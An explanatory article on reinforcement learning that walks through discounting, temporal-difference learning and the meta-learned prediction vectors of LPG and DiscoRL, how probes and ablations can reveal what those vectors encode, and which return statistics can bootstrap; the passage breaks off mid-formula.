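# What learned prediction vectors in reinforcement-learning agents come to represent, and how to inspect them

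## Values, discount factors and predictions with no preset meaning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Besides choosing actions, most agents output predictions, usually of how much reward lies ahead, and the designer decides what each prediction is about. A few recent agents instead output a prediction vector, a list of numbers for each state or for each state and action, and a learned procedure determines during training what those numbers should become. The numbers have no preset meaning, so researchers have to inspect them to find out what they represent.

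### Reward, return and value

Agent and environment interact in discrete steps. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ, a description of its situation such as its square in a maze, and picks an action. The environment responds with a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning aims to make the return large, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with delayed rewards counting for less:

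Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. Chance may enter through the policy or the environment, so one state can lead to many different returns. The value function is their average, the expected return from state s when the agent follows π:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

A value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. The same square is worth less to an agent that wanders than to one that walks straight to the goal. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards.

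The return contains a smaller copy of itself, since Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking averages on both sides gives the one-step Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γVπ(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

In a small environment with known rules, this is a set of linear equations, one per state, which can be solved exactly. The solution is the true value, which the agent only estimates. The true value is still defined in other environments, but *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) notes that an agent's error against it can rarely be measured exactly. This is one reason grid worlds, small mazes made of squares, are convenient for inspecting predictions.

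### The discount factor as a horizon

With discount factor γ, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1−γ). This number is also the agent's horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter much. It is 200 steps at γ = 0.995 and 10 steps at γ = 0.9. Sutton and colleagues note that discounting has the same effect as a world that ends with probability 1−γ at each step. Such a world lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

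Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and if every step gives the same reward, they carry a little over a third of the total weight. A reward delayed by 200 steps keeps about 37% of its weight with a discount factor of 0.995, but less than a billionth with 0.9.

Designers choose γ partly for convenience. In Atari console games, a standard test for these agents, the real aim is the undiscounted total of points. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, explain that designers discount anyway because the undiscounted target can be hard to learn, but that discounting risks biasing the agent away from the real aim. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* criticizes discounting more generally for introducing an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1−γ).

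Changing γ can also reverse a preference. In a small example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chooses between two branches, and the right-hand one gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5, 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.25 at γ = 0.995. The left branch is the better choice when γ is very small or very large, and the right branch is better in between. Values at two discount factors therefore give different information about the same future, and an agent may have reason to keep both. Similarly, Romoff and colleagues split a long-horizon value into a series of components built from the differences between values at smaller discount factors.

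### Temporal-difference learning and bootstrapping

An agent seldom knows the rules of its environment, so it has to estimate values from experience. Temporal-difference learning does this one step at a time. After each step it forms a target from the reward just received and the current estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

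Here α is the step size. The target includes one of the agent's own predictions, made one step later. This is called bootstrapping.

In an example chain of three states, the agent always moves from A to B to C and then stops. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving C and nothing before. With γ = 0.9, the true values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. All estimates start at zero, and α = 0.5.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
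|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After pass 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass only C changes, because only C has a reward right after it. On the second pass the agent leaves B with no reward and arrives at C, whose estimate is now 0.5. The target for B is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and B's estimate moves halfway there from zero, to 0.225. State A stays at zero until the third pass, because value spreads backwards from the reward by one state per pass.

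The agent could instead wait until the episode ends and use the actual return, which would put V(A) at 0.405 after one pass. On a chain this short, with no randomness, the agent learns faster by waiting. Bootstrapping is useful when episodes are long or outcomes are noisy, because the agent can learn before the episode ends, and an estimate for B that draws on many earlier visits is a steadier target than a single outcome. Bootstrapped estimates also provably converge to the true values if the policy is fixed, each state has its own table entry, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

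### Auxiliary predictions

Auxiliary predictions are outputs other than the policy and value that the designer trains from the same experience as the policy. In a neural network they usually share their early layers with the policy, so training them also changes the features the agent uses to choose its actions. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined training loss as the main loss plus a weighted sum of the auxiliary losses. Their examples include predicting whether an episode is about to end and predicting values over several horizons at once. They add that no theory guarantees that such a task will help the main one.

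Training an agent on extra predictions can help a good deal in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained an agent called UNREAL with several extra tasks. In one, the network saw three recent frames and had to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. In another, it estimated how much the agent could change the pixels in each cell of a grid laid over the screen. On a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance, against 54% for the same agent without the additions, and it learned about ten times faster. The agent did not use the reward predictor to choose actions or compute value targets, so the predictor affected the agent only by shaping the network's shared features.

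All these outputs have a preset meaning, which comes from the training target. A next-reward prediction has the next reward as its target, and Jaderberg and colleagues liken it to a value with γ = 0. The general value function extends the idea to any signal at all. It replaces the reward with a chosen quantity C, the cumulant, and predicts its discounted sum:

E[Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s]

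The cumulant might record whether a loud bang has just occurred or whether a tree is in view, two examples from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the cumulant is the reward, the formula gives the ordinary value function. The designer may also let the discount vary from state to state, or make the prediction for a policy other than the one the agent is following.

Sutton and colleagues proposed general value functions as a way to store a robot's knowledge of the world. They treat each value function as a precise question and the learned estimate as its answer, which is accurate to the extent that it matches the true value. One of their examples is the number of moves left in a game, which is a value function with a cumulant of 1 per move and no discounting.

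In the three-state chain, the same network could produce any of these outputs, depending only on the target.

| Output | Target after one step | Output at A, B, C once training has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Value at γ = 0.9 | Reward + 0.9 × value of the next state | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| Next reward | Reward | 0, 0, 1 |
| Steps remaining | 1 + steps remaining from the next state | 3, 2, 1 |

The middle column defines what these numbers stand for and what would count as an error, so nobody needs to examine the trained network to find out.

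### When the target is itself learned

An update rule is the whole procedure that turns experience into changes in an agent's policy and predictions. Many update rules include temporal-difference learning. In meta-learning, researchers train the update rule too, adjusting it so that agents trained with it earn more reward. Two systems also learn the prediction targets. They are the Learned Policy Gradient, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), and the later DiscoRL, described on the project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). In both, a neural network, here called the meta-network, supplies the targets for a prediction vector. Some related agents learn only which cumulants to predict, so their predictions keep the form of a general value function.

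When the target is learned, the middle column of the table holds the output of a neural network. There is no longer a formula that defines what the prediction means or a standard for calling it wrong. The meta-learning objective doesn't provide either, because it rewards any vector that leads to better agents. We therefore have to inspect the vector to find out what it represents, which involves three separate questions.

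**What information does the vector carry?** The usual tool for finding out is a probe, a small model trained afterwards to read a chosen quantity from a network's outputs or internal activations. Suppose the meta-network had settled on steps remaining in the chain above. A probe could then recover the true value perfectly, as 0.9 raised to one less than the number of steps remaining, even though no target had involved reward. No probe could recover it from the next-reward output, because A and B share the output 0 but differ in value. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but is little evidence of why it is there. *Representation in large language models* (2025) counts the failure of every attempted probe as strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is absent. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses that the score always depends on the probe and its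 data as well as on the network. A powerful enough probe may simply memorise its training data.

The update rule may not use everything a prediction vector encodes. For example, a vector might encode both the value and the number of steps remaining, while the meta-network responds only to the value. Studies of language models give good reason to expect this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. To test whether information is used, one has to change or remove it and measure the effect, as in an ablation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment that removed properties from a model's representation and measured the effect on its behaviour. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered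 to the task.

Such experiments usually measure the model's current output, but a prediction vector may not influence the agent's current action. It affects the targets that the update rule computes, and so what the agent learns next. An experimenter may have to let training continue before any effect shows.

Several descriptions of what a vector predicts can fit the same numbers. On the original chain, value and steps remaining each determine the other, so either could describe the vector. Raising the reward on leaving C from 1 to 2 and retraining the vector would show which description is better, because the values would double while the steps remaining would stay the same. A probe can fail for the same reason. *Representation in large language models* discusses work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who examined probes that seemed to read truth from a language model's activations. The probes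 did poorly on negated sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably picked up some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

Even a reliable correlation can leave more than one plausible description of what a prediction represents. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, yet later areas process their signals as information about objects. The better description depends partly on how the signals are used, so evidence about how an agent uses its predictions is relevant too. A learned target might also have no stable description. Oh and colleagues point out that the Learned Policy Gradient lacks the convergence guarantee of temporal-difference learning, so its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge.

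## Two learned update rules that decide what the agent predicts

The Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) and DiscoRL differ in how much their meta-networks have to learn. An LPG agent has no value function, so any estimate of long-term reward has to come from its prediction vector. A DiscoRL agent has an ordinary action value as well as its prediction vectors, so the vectors can represent something else.

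### How an LPG agent learns

For each state s, an LPG agent outputs a policy π(a|s) and a prediction vector y(s). The vector consists of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, like the probabilities of 30 categories. Oh and colleagues borrowed this form partly from distributional reinforcement learning, in which each category stands for a particular return, but LPG's categories are not assigned to returns or anything else in advance.

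The update rule is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries memory from each item to the next. Its parameters are η, and the agent's parameters are θ. One update of the agent goes as follows.

1. The agent acts for 20 steps in each of 64 parallel copies of its environment.
2. Each step yields a short record: the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor, the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, and the vectors y(Sₜ) and y(Sₜ₊₁).
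3. The LSTM processes the 20 records backwards, from the last step to the first, so its output for a step can depend on everything that happened later in the trajectory. For each step it produces a single number π̂ and a target vector ŷ with 30 entries.
4. The agent changes its parameters in the direction

Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇θ log π(a|s) − α_y ∇θ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)]

The first term changes the policy. A positive π̂ makes the chosen action more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. The second term moves the prediction vector towards its target, with α_y setting how strongly. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

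KL(y ‖ ŷ) = Σᵢ yᵢ log(yᵢ / ŷᵢ)

With two categories instead of 30, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and a target of (0.9, 0.1) have a divergence of 0.51. The divergence falls to 0.15 when the prediction reaches (0.7, 0.3), and to zero when the prediction matches the target.

The records leave out the observation and the identity of the action, so the same update rule can train agents in a maze with 18 actions and in an Atari game, even though the observations look very different.

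The LSTM also receives y indirectly. The appendix to the LPG paper describes a small network φ, with one layer of 16 units, that first reduces each 30-entry vector to one number. Two of the LSTM's six inputs at each step are φ(y(Sₜ)) and φ(y(Sₜ₊₁)). The target ŷ that the LSTM outputs still has all 30 entries. A probe of the full vector y may therefore find information that never reaches the LSTM.

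A hand-designed actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with a value function, would fit the same template. Suppose φ(y(s)) were equal to the value of s. The LSTM could then output the temporal-difference error as its policy signal,

π̂ = Rₜ₊₁ + γφ(y(Sₜ₊₁)) − φ(y(Sₜ))

and choose ŷ so that φ(ŷ) equals Rₜ₊₁ + γφ(y(Sₜ₊₁)). Nothing in the design requires this solution, and the LSTM starts from random parameters.

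The short trajectories do create a need for something like it. Most training episodes last between 20 and 2,000 steps, so a 20-step trajectory often ends well before the episode does. If two trajectories contain no reward, and one ends near a goal while the other ends in an empty corner, their rewards and termination flags are identical. Only the agent's own outputs can differ, and y is the only output whose content the update rule can shape freely. To train an agent for distant rewards, LPG has to make y carry some information about what happens after the trajectory ends.

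### How the prediction vector acquires a use

An agent's lifetime begins with random parameters θ₀ and runs through N updates to θ_N. Oh and colleagues look for the η that maximises the expected return G at the end of a lifetime, averaged over environments and starting parameters. The meta-gradient is the direction in which to change η:

Δη ∝ E[∇η log π_θN(a|s) G]

This resembles an ordinary policy gradient, except that the derivative is with respect to η. The final policy depends on η because η shaped every update that led to it, so computing the derivative means backpropagating through those updates. Doing this for a whole lifetime would take too much memory, so LPG backpropagates through a sliding window of five updates. A typical grid-world lifetime, by comparison, contains about 2,300 updates (3 million steps at 1,280 steps per update).

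The prediction vector y can acquire a use only if the window contains more than one update. In most of LPG's training environments, the agent is a table with separate entries for the policy and the prediction vector in each state. Suppose a small change in η alters the target ŷ for some state. In the first update, the agent moves y towards the new target, but the new target does not affect its policy entries. In the second update, the LSTM receives the altered y and produces a different π̂, which changes the policy. Only then can ŷ affect the return, so with a single update the return would provide no information about which targets are good.

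When the agent is a neural network, training y can also help the policy through the layers they share, as with auxiliary predictions. y could then be useful to the agent even if the LSTM made no use of it. This can't happen in the table-based agents, which have no shared layers, so LPG is the simpler of the two systems to reason about.

Meta-training was unstable, so the paper adds four regularisation terms to the meta-gradient. Two are bonuses for the entropy of the policy and of y, and two penalise large values of π̂ and ŷ. These terms affect the agent only through the update rule. Entropy is highest when all categories have equal probability, so the bonus on y discourages vectors that put nearly all the probability on one category. Some of the pattern in a trained vector may therefore come from the regularisation rather than from anything the agent needs to predict. The update rule also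 receives no observations, so it cannot adjust its step sizes to the environment. A separate procedure therefore chooses a learning rate and a value of α_y for each environment during meta-training.

Only the outer training loop uses a conventional value function. To reduce noise, it estimates the meta-gradient with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard hand-designed method that requires values. The update rule never receives those values, during meta-training or afterwards.

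### LPG's training environments and results

LPG's training set contains 15 toy environments, five of each of three kinds.

- **Tabular grid worlds** are small mazes whose objects keep their positions throughout an agent's lifetime. One has 13 × 13 squares and two objects, worth 1 and −1, and an episode ends when the agent collects either of them or after 50 steps.
- **Random grid worlds** put the objects in new places in every episode. The number of possible states is then too large for a table, and the agents are neural networks.
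- **Delayed chains** offer two actions at each step, but only the first choice matters. It determines whether the agent receives 1 or −1 at the end, up to 50 steps later. Some versions add random rewards along the way.

Meta-training ran 960 lifetimes in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total, which took roughly 24 hours on 16 TPU-v2 cores. On most of the training environments, new agents trained with LPG did better than agents trained with A2C.

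Meta-training included no Atari games, yet agents trained with LPG scored above human level on 14 of the 57 games in the standard set. Oh and colleagues did, however, use two of those games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the best version of the rule and its settings. LPG scored lower than A2C on Atari overall, although it scored higher on a few games. Performance on Atari rose with the number of toy environments in the training set, and the delayed chains were especially helpful.

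The Atari agents had one extra output, a baseline f(s) that the update subtracts from π̂. The baseline learns to predict π̂, the LSTM's output, so it is not a value function in the usual sense. The grid-world experiments in which the researchers examined y did not use it.

### What a DiscoRL agent predicts

Oh and colleagues published DiscoRL in *Nature* in 2025 as *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) lists the agent's five outputs as follows.

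| Output | What it depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π(s) | State | Probability of each action |
| Prediction vector y(s) | State | None preset |
| Prediction vector z(s, a) | State and action | None preset |
| Action value q(s, a) | State and action | Expected return after taking action a |
| Policy prediction p(s, a) | State and action | The agent's policy one step after taking action a |

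The prediction vectors y and z parallel the state-value function V(s) and the action-value function Q(s, a). With z, an agent can make a different prediction for each action, which an LPG agent cannot do. Both vectors are also much longer than LPG's. In the released version, y has 600 entries and z has 600 for each action, or 10,800 in an Atari game with 18 actions.

The action value q has a similar format, a categorical distribution over 601 bins, but each bin stands for a fixed return. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes how q works in the released code. The bins are evenly spaced from −300 to 300 on a compressed scale, where a return of 1,000 becomes about 31.6. Averaging the bin positions, weighted by their probabilities, and then undoing the compression gives the value. The target for q comes from Retrace, a hand-designed formula that combines several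 steps of reward with the agent's own later values and corrects for experience gathered under an older policy.

All five outputs learn by moving towards targets. In simplified form the loss is

L(θ) = E[D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux]

where D is a distance of the Kullback–Leibler kind. The meta-network supplies π̂, ŷ and ẑ. L_aux covers q and p, whose targets the designers fixed. In LPG, π̂ is a single number that makes the chosen action more or less likely. In DiscoRL it is a whole target policy, with a probability for every action.

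### The DiscoRL meta-network

The meta-network is again an LSTM that runs backwards over a short trajectory, taking in rewards, episode endings and the agent's outputs. A community model page by Asystemoffields, *disco-103*, lists 754,778 parameters for the released version, which is small for a modern neural network. It also lists advantages among the inputs. An advantage estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average, and the agent can compute it from q. Information about value can therefore reach the meta-network without passing through y or z, so short trajectories put much less pressure on y to represent distant rewards than they do in LPG.

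The update rule still has a scalar bottleneck. The documentation for *disco-torch*, a PyTorch port of the code, lists two small networks, one for y and one for z, that each reduce 600 entries to 16 units and then to one number. The targets that the rule outputs again have 600 entries each. The documentation calls y a "value prediction vector", but this is the port's own label, and nothing in the training procedure makes y a value.

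The meta-network also has a component that LPG lacks, a second LSTM with 128 units that keeps its memory from one update to the next throughout the agent's lifetime. It receives averages over each batch of experience, and its output adjusts the LSTM that processes the trajectories. The same trajectory can therefore produce different targets early and late in training, so what y predicts may change as the agent learns. In the simple game Catch, Luo found that agents learned well with rewards scaled anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. When the memory was held at zero, they learned well only with rewards scaled from one to a thousand times.

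### Meta-training DiscoRL

The aim is the same as for LPG. By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is approximately

∇ηJ(η) ≈ E[(∇ηθ)(∇θJ(θ))]

J is the agents' return. The factor ∇θJ(θ) describes how the return would change with the agent's parameters, and any standard policy-gradient method can estimate it. The factor ∇ηθ describes how those parameters would change if the update rule were slightly different, and computing it requires backpropagation through the agent's learning. DiscoRL backpropagates through 20 updates and LPG through five, so a prediction in DiscoRL has more time to prove useful. Like LPG, DiscoRL uses an entropy regulariser to discourage the meta-network from making the predictions nearly certain, and DiscoRL applies it to both y and z.

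Differentiating through 20 updates of a large network takes a lot of computation and memory. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) provided part of the solution in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. They reorganised the calculation and cut memory use by more than a factor of ten compared with standard implementations. DiscoRL's agents also had much longer lifetimes than most of LPG's. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, gives the DiscoRL lifetimes as 20 to 200 million steps.

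### Disco57 and Disco103

There are two versions of the discovered rule, named after the number of environments in their training sets.

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 57 Atari games | The same 57, plus ProcGen and the 30 tasks of DMLab-30 |
| Agents in parallel | 128 | 206 |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |
| Publicly released weights | No | Yes |

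ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. On Atari, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, scaled so that random play is 0 and a human reference player is 1. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, that was higher than any published hand-designed rule achieved. The agents were new but the games were the ones used for discovery, so the result is not directly comparable with LPG's transfer from toy environments to Atari. On games outside its training set, Disco57 beat the published methods it was compared with on ProcGen, and its score on the dungeon game NetHack would have placed third in a 2021 competition.

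Disco103 performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter, a survival game that neither rule was trained on.

Google DeepMind's repository, *DiscoRL* (2025), contains the weights of Disco103 only. Luo points out that the original analyses of what the predictions mean used Disco57. Running those analyses on the public weights would therefore not be a strict replication, but it would test whether the findings also hold for a different rule.

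Small experiments with Disco103 take little compute, but they don't always produce a competent agent. *disco-torch* reports perfect play in Catch after 400 training steps. But Luo trained 30 agents on the Atari game Pong with a limited budget, and all of them stayed close to the lowest possible score. Gaspard gave small agents 4 million steps on each of six standard tasks, and Disco103 fell behind DQN, a well-known hand-designed method, on four of them. A prediction vector from an agent that failed to learn would be poor evidence of what the rule normally makes agents predict.

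### Later variants

Several later systems keep a prediction vector with no preset meaning. GROOVE, from *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), retains LPG's architecture and calls y the "bootstrap vector". Unlike LPG, it selects training grid worlds where the current rule does badly compared with a reference algorithm. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) extends LPG so that the rule can use how far an agent is through its training. The paper suggests that y might encode more than value, for instance how often the agent visits a state.

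GREMLIN, which Gaspard published in November 2026, applies DiscoRL's procedure to 16 games whose dynamics and rewards come from random neural networks. Its agents have a prediction vector of 600 numbers. After about 225 million steps of discovery, the rule trained better agents than the untrained rule did on all 26 test games, but these agents still did worse than DQN on most of them. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, also November 2026) starts from Disco103 and continues its meta-training on tasks where two or more agents learn together, producing 48 modified rules. Since the meaning of y and z depends on the rule, findings about Disco103 may not apply to these modified rules.

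### What each rule has to invent

In both systems, the designers chose the form of the vectors and how the agent moves towards its targets. The table lists what else they supplied and what they left to meta-learning.

| Part of the algorithm | LPG | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the prediction vectors | Given: y(s), 30 categories | Given: y(s) and z(s, a), 600 categories each in Disco103 |
| Meaning of the prediction vectors | To invent | To invent |
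| Estimate of long-term reward | To invent | Given: q(s, a), trained with Retrace |
| Prediction of the next policy | Not supplied | Given: p(s, a) |
| Bootstrapping | To invent | Given for q, to invent for y and z |
| Policy update | Form given; the weight π̂ is to invent | Form given; the target policy π̂ is to invent |
| Memory across updates | None | Structure given; its use is to invent |

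## What a prediction vector can encode in theory

An ordinary value function needs only one number per state. LPG's prediction vector has 30 numbers that add up to 1, so 29 of them can vary freely. The vectors in Disco103 are twenty times as long. The extra numbers could hold values at several discount factors, or information that no value contains. But bootstrapping can keep only some quantities accurate, and an entry's position in the vector doesn't indicate what it means.

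### Values and the reward timeline

A value adds up rewards from many different times. To separate them, let rₖ(s) be the reward that the agent can expect after a delay of k steps if it starts in state s and follows its policy:

rₖ(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁₊ₖ | Sₜ = s]

The list r₀(s), r₁(s), r₂(s), … is the state's expected reward timeline. The value at discount factor γ is a weighted sum of its entries:

Vγ(s) = Σₖ γᵏ rₖ(s) = r₀(s) + γr₁(s) + γ²r₂(s) + …

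As long as the policy stays the same, changing γ changes the weights and leaves the timeline as it was.

Suppose state A leads to a reward of 1 after 10 steps, state B leads to a reward of 1.222 after 50 steps, and there are no other rewards.

| | Value at γ = 0.995 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 × 0.995¹⁰ = 0.951 | 1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 |
| State B | 1.222 × 0.995⁵⁰ = 0.951 | 1.222 × 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.006 |

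An agent that stored only the value at 0.995 could not tell the two states apart. No formula could convert that value into the value at 0.9, because 0.951 would have to map to both 0.349 for A and 0.006 for B. A vector that contains both values distinguishes the states.

Values at all discount factors determine the whole timeline. At γ = 0, the value is r₀. Subtracting r₀ from the value and dividing by γ leaves r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which approaches r₁ as γ approaches zero. Repeating these steps gives r₂, r₃ and so on. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) describes the same relationship as a z-transform, a standard tool for converting a sequence into a function and back.

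### How much a finite set of values reveals

A real agent can store only a finite number of values, and each one is a single measurement of the timeline. Two values are enough to recover the timeline if it contains only one reward. If that reward comes at delay k, the value at discount 0.9 divided by the value at discount 0.995 equals (0.9/0.995)ᵏ, whatever the size of the reward. For state A the ratio is 0.367, so k = 10, and the size of the reward can then be calculated from either value.

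If a state can lead to more than one reward, the same two values fit many timelines. For example, a third state, C, could lead to a reward of 0.586 after 5 steps and another of 0.487 after 50 steps. Its values match A's at both of the original discount factors, so telling the two states apart requires a third discount factor.

| | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.951 | 0.599 | 0.349 |
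| State B | 0.951 | 0.094 | 0.006 |
| State C | 0.951 | 0.491 | 0.349 |

If the timeline has at most T entries, exact values at T different discount factors determine it. LPG's longest training episodes last 2,000 steps, so a vector of 30 numbers could hold only a coarse summary of a timeline that long.

Discount factors that lie close together give nearly the same measurement. At γ = 0.994, A is worth 0.942 and B is worth 0.904, so a modest estimation error could hide the difference between them. The problem is easy to see when rewards can arrive only at delays 0 and 1. Values at two discount factors a and b then give

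r₁ = (Vₐ − V_b) / (a − b)

An error of 0.01 in one of the values changes the answer by 0.025 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 2 if they are 0.995 and 0.99. A designer can avoid such redundancy by spreading the horizons out. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* uses ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. The first nine give horizons that roughly double from 2 steps to 512, and the last gives an infinite horizon.

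Masset and colleagues tested how much a network could recover from imperfect values. Their simulated agent moved along a track of 15 states with a single reward, whose size and position changed from episode to episode. In each episode the agent used temporal-difference learning to learn the value of the first state under each discount factor. A small neural network then estimated the time of the reward from these values alone. The network did better with three discount factors (0.6, 0.9 and 0.99) than with one. With two rewards on the track, five discount factors worked better than three.

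They also randomised the learning rate and the number of updates. A small near reward and a large distant one rarely have exactly the same value, so without this noise the network could have memorised which value went with which delay. Probes can memorise in the same way, so they need testing on environments they weren't trained on.

The direct mathematical inverse performed poorly in these tasks because it is very sensitive to noise, which is why the experiment used a trained network. A smoothed version can still be useful. Masset and colleagues recorded 50 dopamine neurons in mice while smells signalled that water would arrive after a delay of 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. The neurons' responses fitted a range of discount factors, and the smoothed inverse recovered the delays better when it used this range than when it assumed one discount factor for all the neurons.

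### Why several horizons can be useful

Meta-training favors storing values at several discount factors only if doing so helps agents earn more. These values might help by revealing the timing of rewards before learning has finished. In the three-state chain from the first section, A's estimate after three passes is 0.101, one eighth of its true value of 0.81. With γ = 0.5, the estimate would also be one eighth of its true value. The ratio between the two estimates is therefore already correct, although both are far too low. Masset and colleagues prove a general version of this result for positive rewards that always arrive at the same times, provided the estimates start from similar values and learn at similar rates.

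A single low estimate, by contrast, could mean either that the reward is distant or that the agent has seldom visited the state. The distinction matters for LPG because its update rule uses the predictions throughout the agent's lifetime, including early on, when they are inaccurate.

Different horizons can also suit different parts of a task. In their 2023 preprint, Masset and colleagues describe a maze with two branching points and random rewards at most states. The large, reliable reward was far from one branching point and close to the other. After only three trajectories, the best agent with one discount factor chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 94% for an agent with two. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, the best horizon was 16 to 32 steps for collecting 40 scattered rewards on a grid, and 128 steps in a four-room maze with a large reward that disappeared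 after a time limit. An update rule that must work in many environments could benefit from several horizons.

Learning several values can help even an agent that acts on only one of them. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) modified Rainbow, a strong hand-designed agent for Atari games. The modified network had shared early layers and a small output layer for each discount factor. One version combined all the values to choose its actions, and it beat ordinary Rainbow on 14 of 19 games. Another version learned the same values but used only one discount factor to choose its actions, and it did nearly as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from better shared features. In a separate test on ten games, however, the additional values interacted badly with prioritised replay, a method for choosing which past experience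 to learn from, and performance fell on four of the games.

Shared features could bring DiscoRL agents the same benefit, but not LPG's table-based agents, which have none.

### Which quantities can bootstrap on themselves

A value at one discount factor is easy to maintain by bootstrapping because its target needs only the reward and the same value at the next state. Many other quantities lack this property, including the variance of the return, which measures how much the return differs from one episode to another. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to X or Y, with no reward on the way and no discounting. If X and Y both always give a return of 0, the variance at the first state is 0. If X always gives 0 and Y always gives 10, the variance there is 25. The variance at X and at Y is zero in both cases, so the variances at the next states do not determine the variance at the first.

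Storing the mean as well solves the problem. The mean return m and the mean squared return q satisfy

m(s) = E[R + γm(s′)]

q(s) = E[R² + 2γR m(s′) + γ²q(s′)]

where R is the next reward and s′ the next state. The variance is q − m². Both targets use only R, γ, and the two stored quantities at s′.

In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) call a set of statistics of the return G "Bellman closed" if every statistic in the set at the present state can be computed from the next reward, the discount factor and the same statistics at the next state. The formula must be the same in every environment. The mean alone is Bellman closed, as are the mean and variance together, and the first K moments (the means of G, G² and so on up to Gᴷ).

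The median is not closed. Suppose a state leads to X with probability 0.6 and to Y with probability 0.4, again with no reward or discounting, and Y always gives a return of 10.

| Returns at X | Median at X | Median at Y | Median at the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 with probability 0.6, otherwise 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the second case, the overall probability of a return of 0 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the median moves to 10 even though the medians at X and Y are unchanged. Adding more quantiles, such as the points below which 25% or 75% of returns fall, doesn't make the set closed. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves the stronger result that no additional statistics can close a set of quantiles.

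Rowland and colleagues show that if a finite closed set contains only averages of functions of the return, it must carry the same information as the first few moments. The largest possible return is not an average, so the theorem does not cover it, and *Bellman Unbiasedness* shows that it can be closed. It equals the largest R + γM(s′) over all possible next steps, where M(s′) is the largest possible return from the next state s′.

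A set that is not closed can still be useful. Categorical distributional reinforcement learning, which stores the probabilities of a fixed list of returns, is not closed, but its errors shrink as the list grows. For K evenly spaced returns that cover the possible range, Rowland and colleagues bound the average error by

γ / (2(1 − γ)(K − 1))

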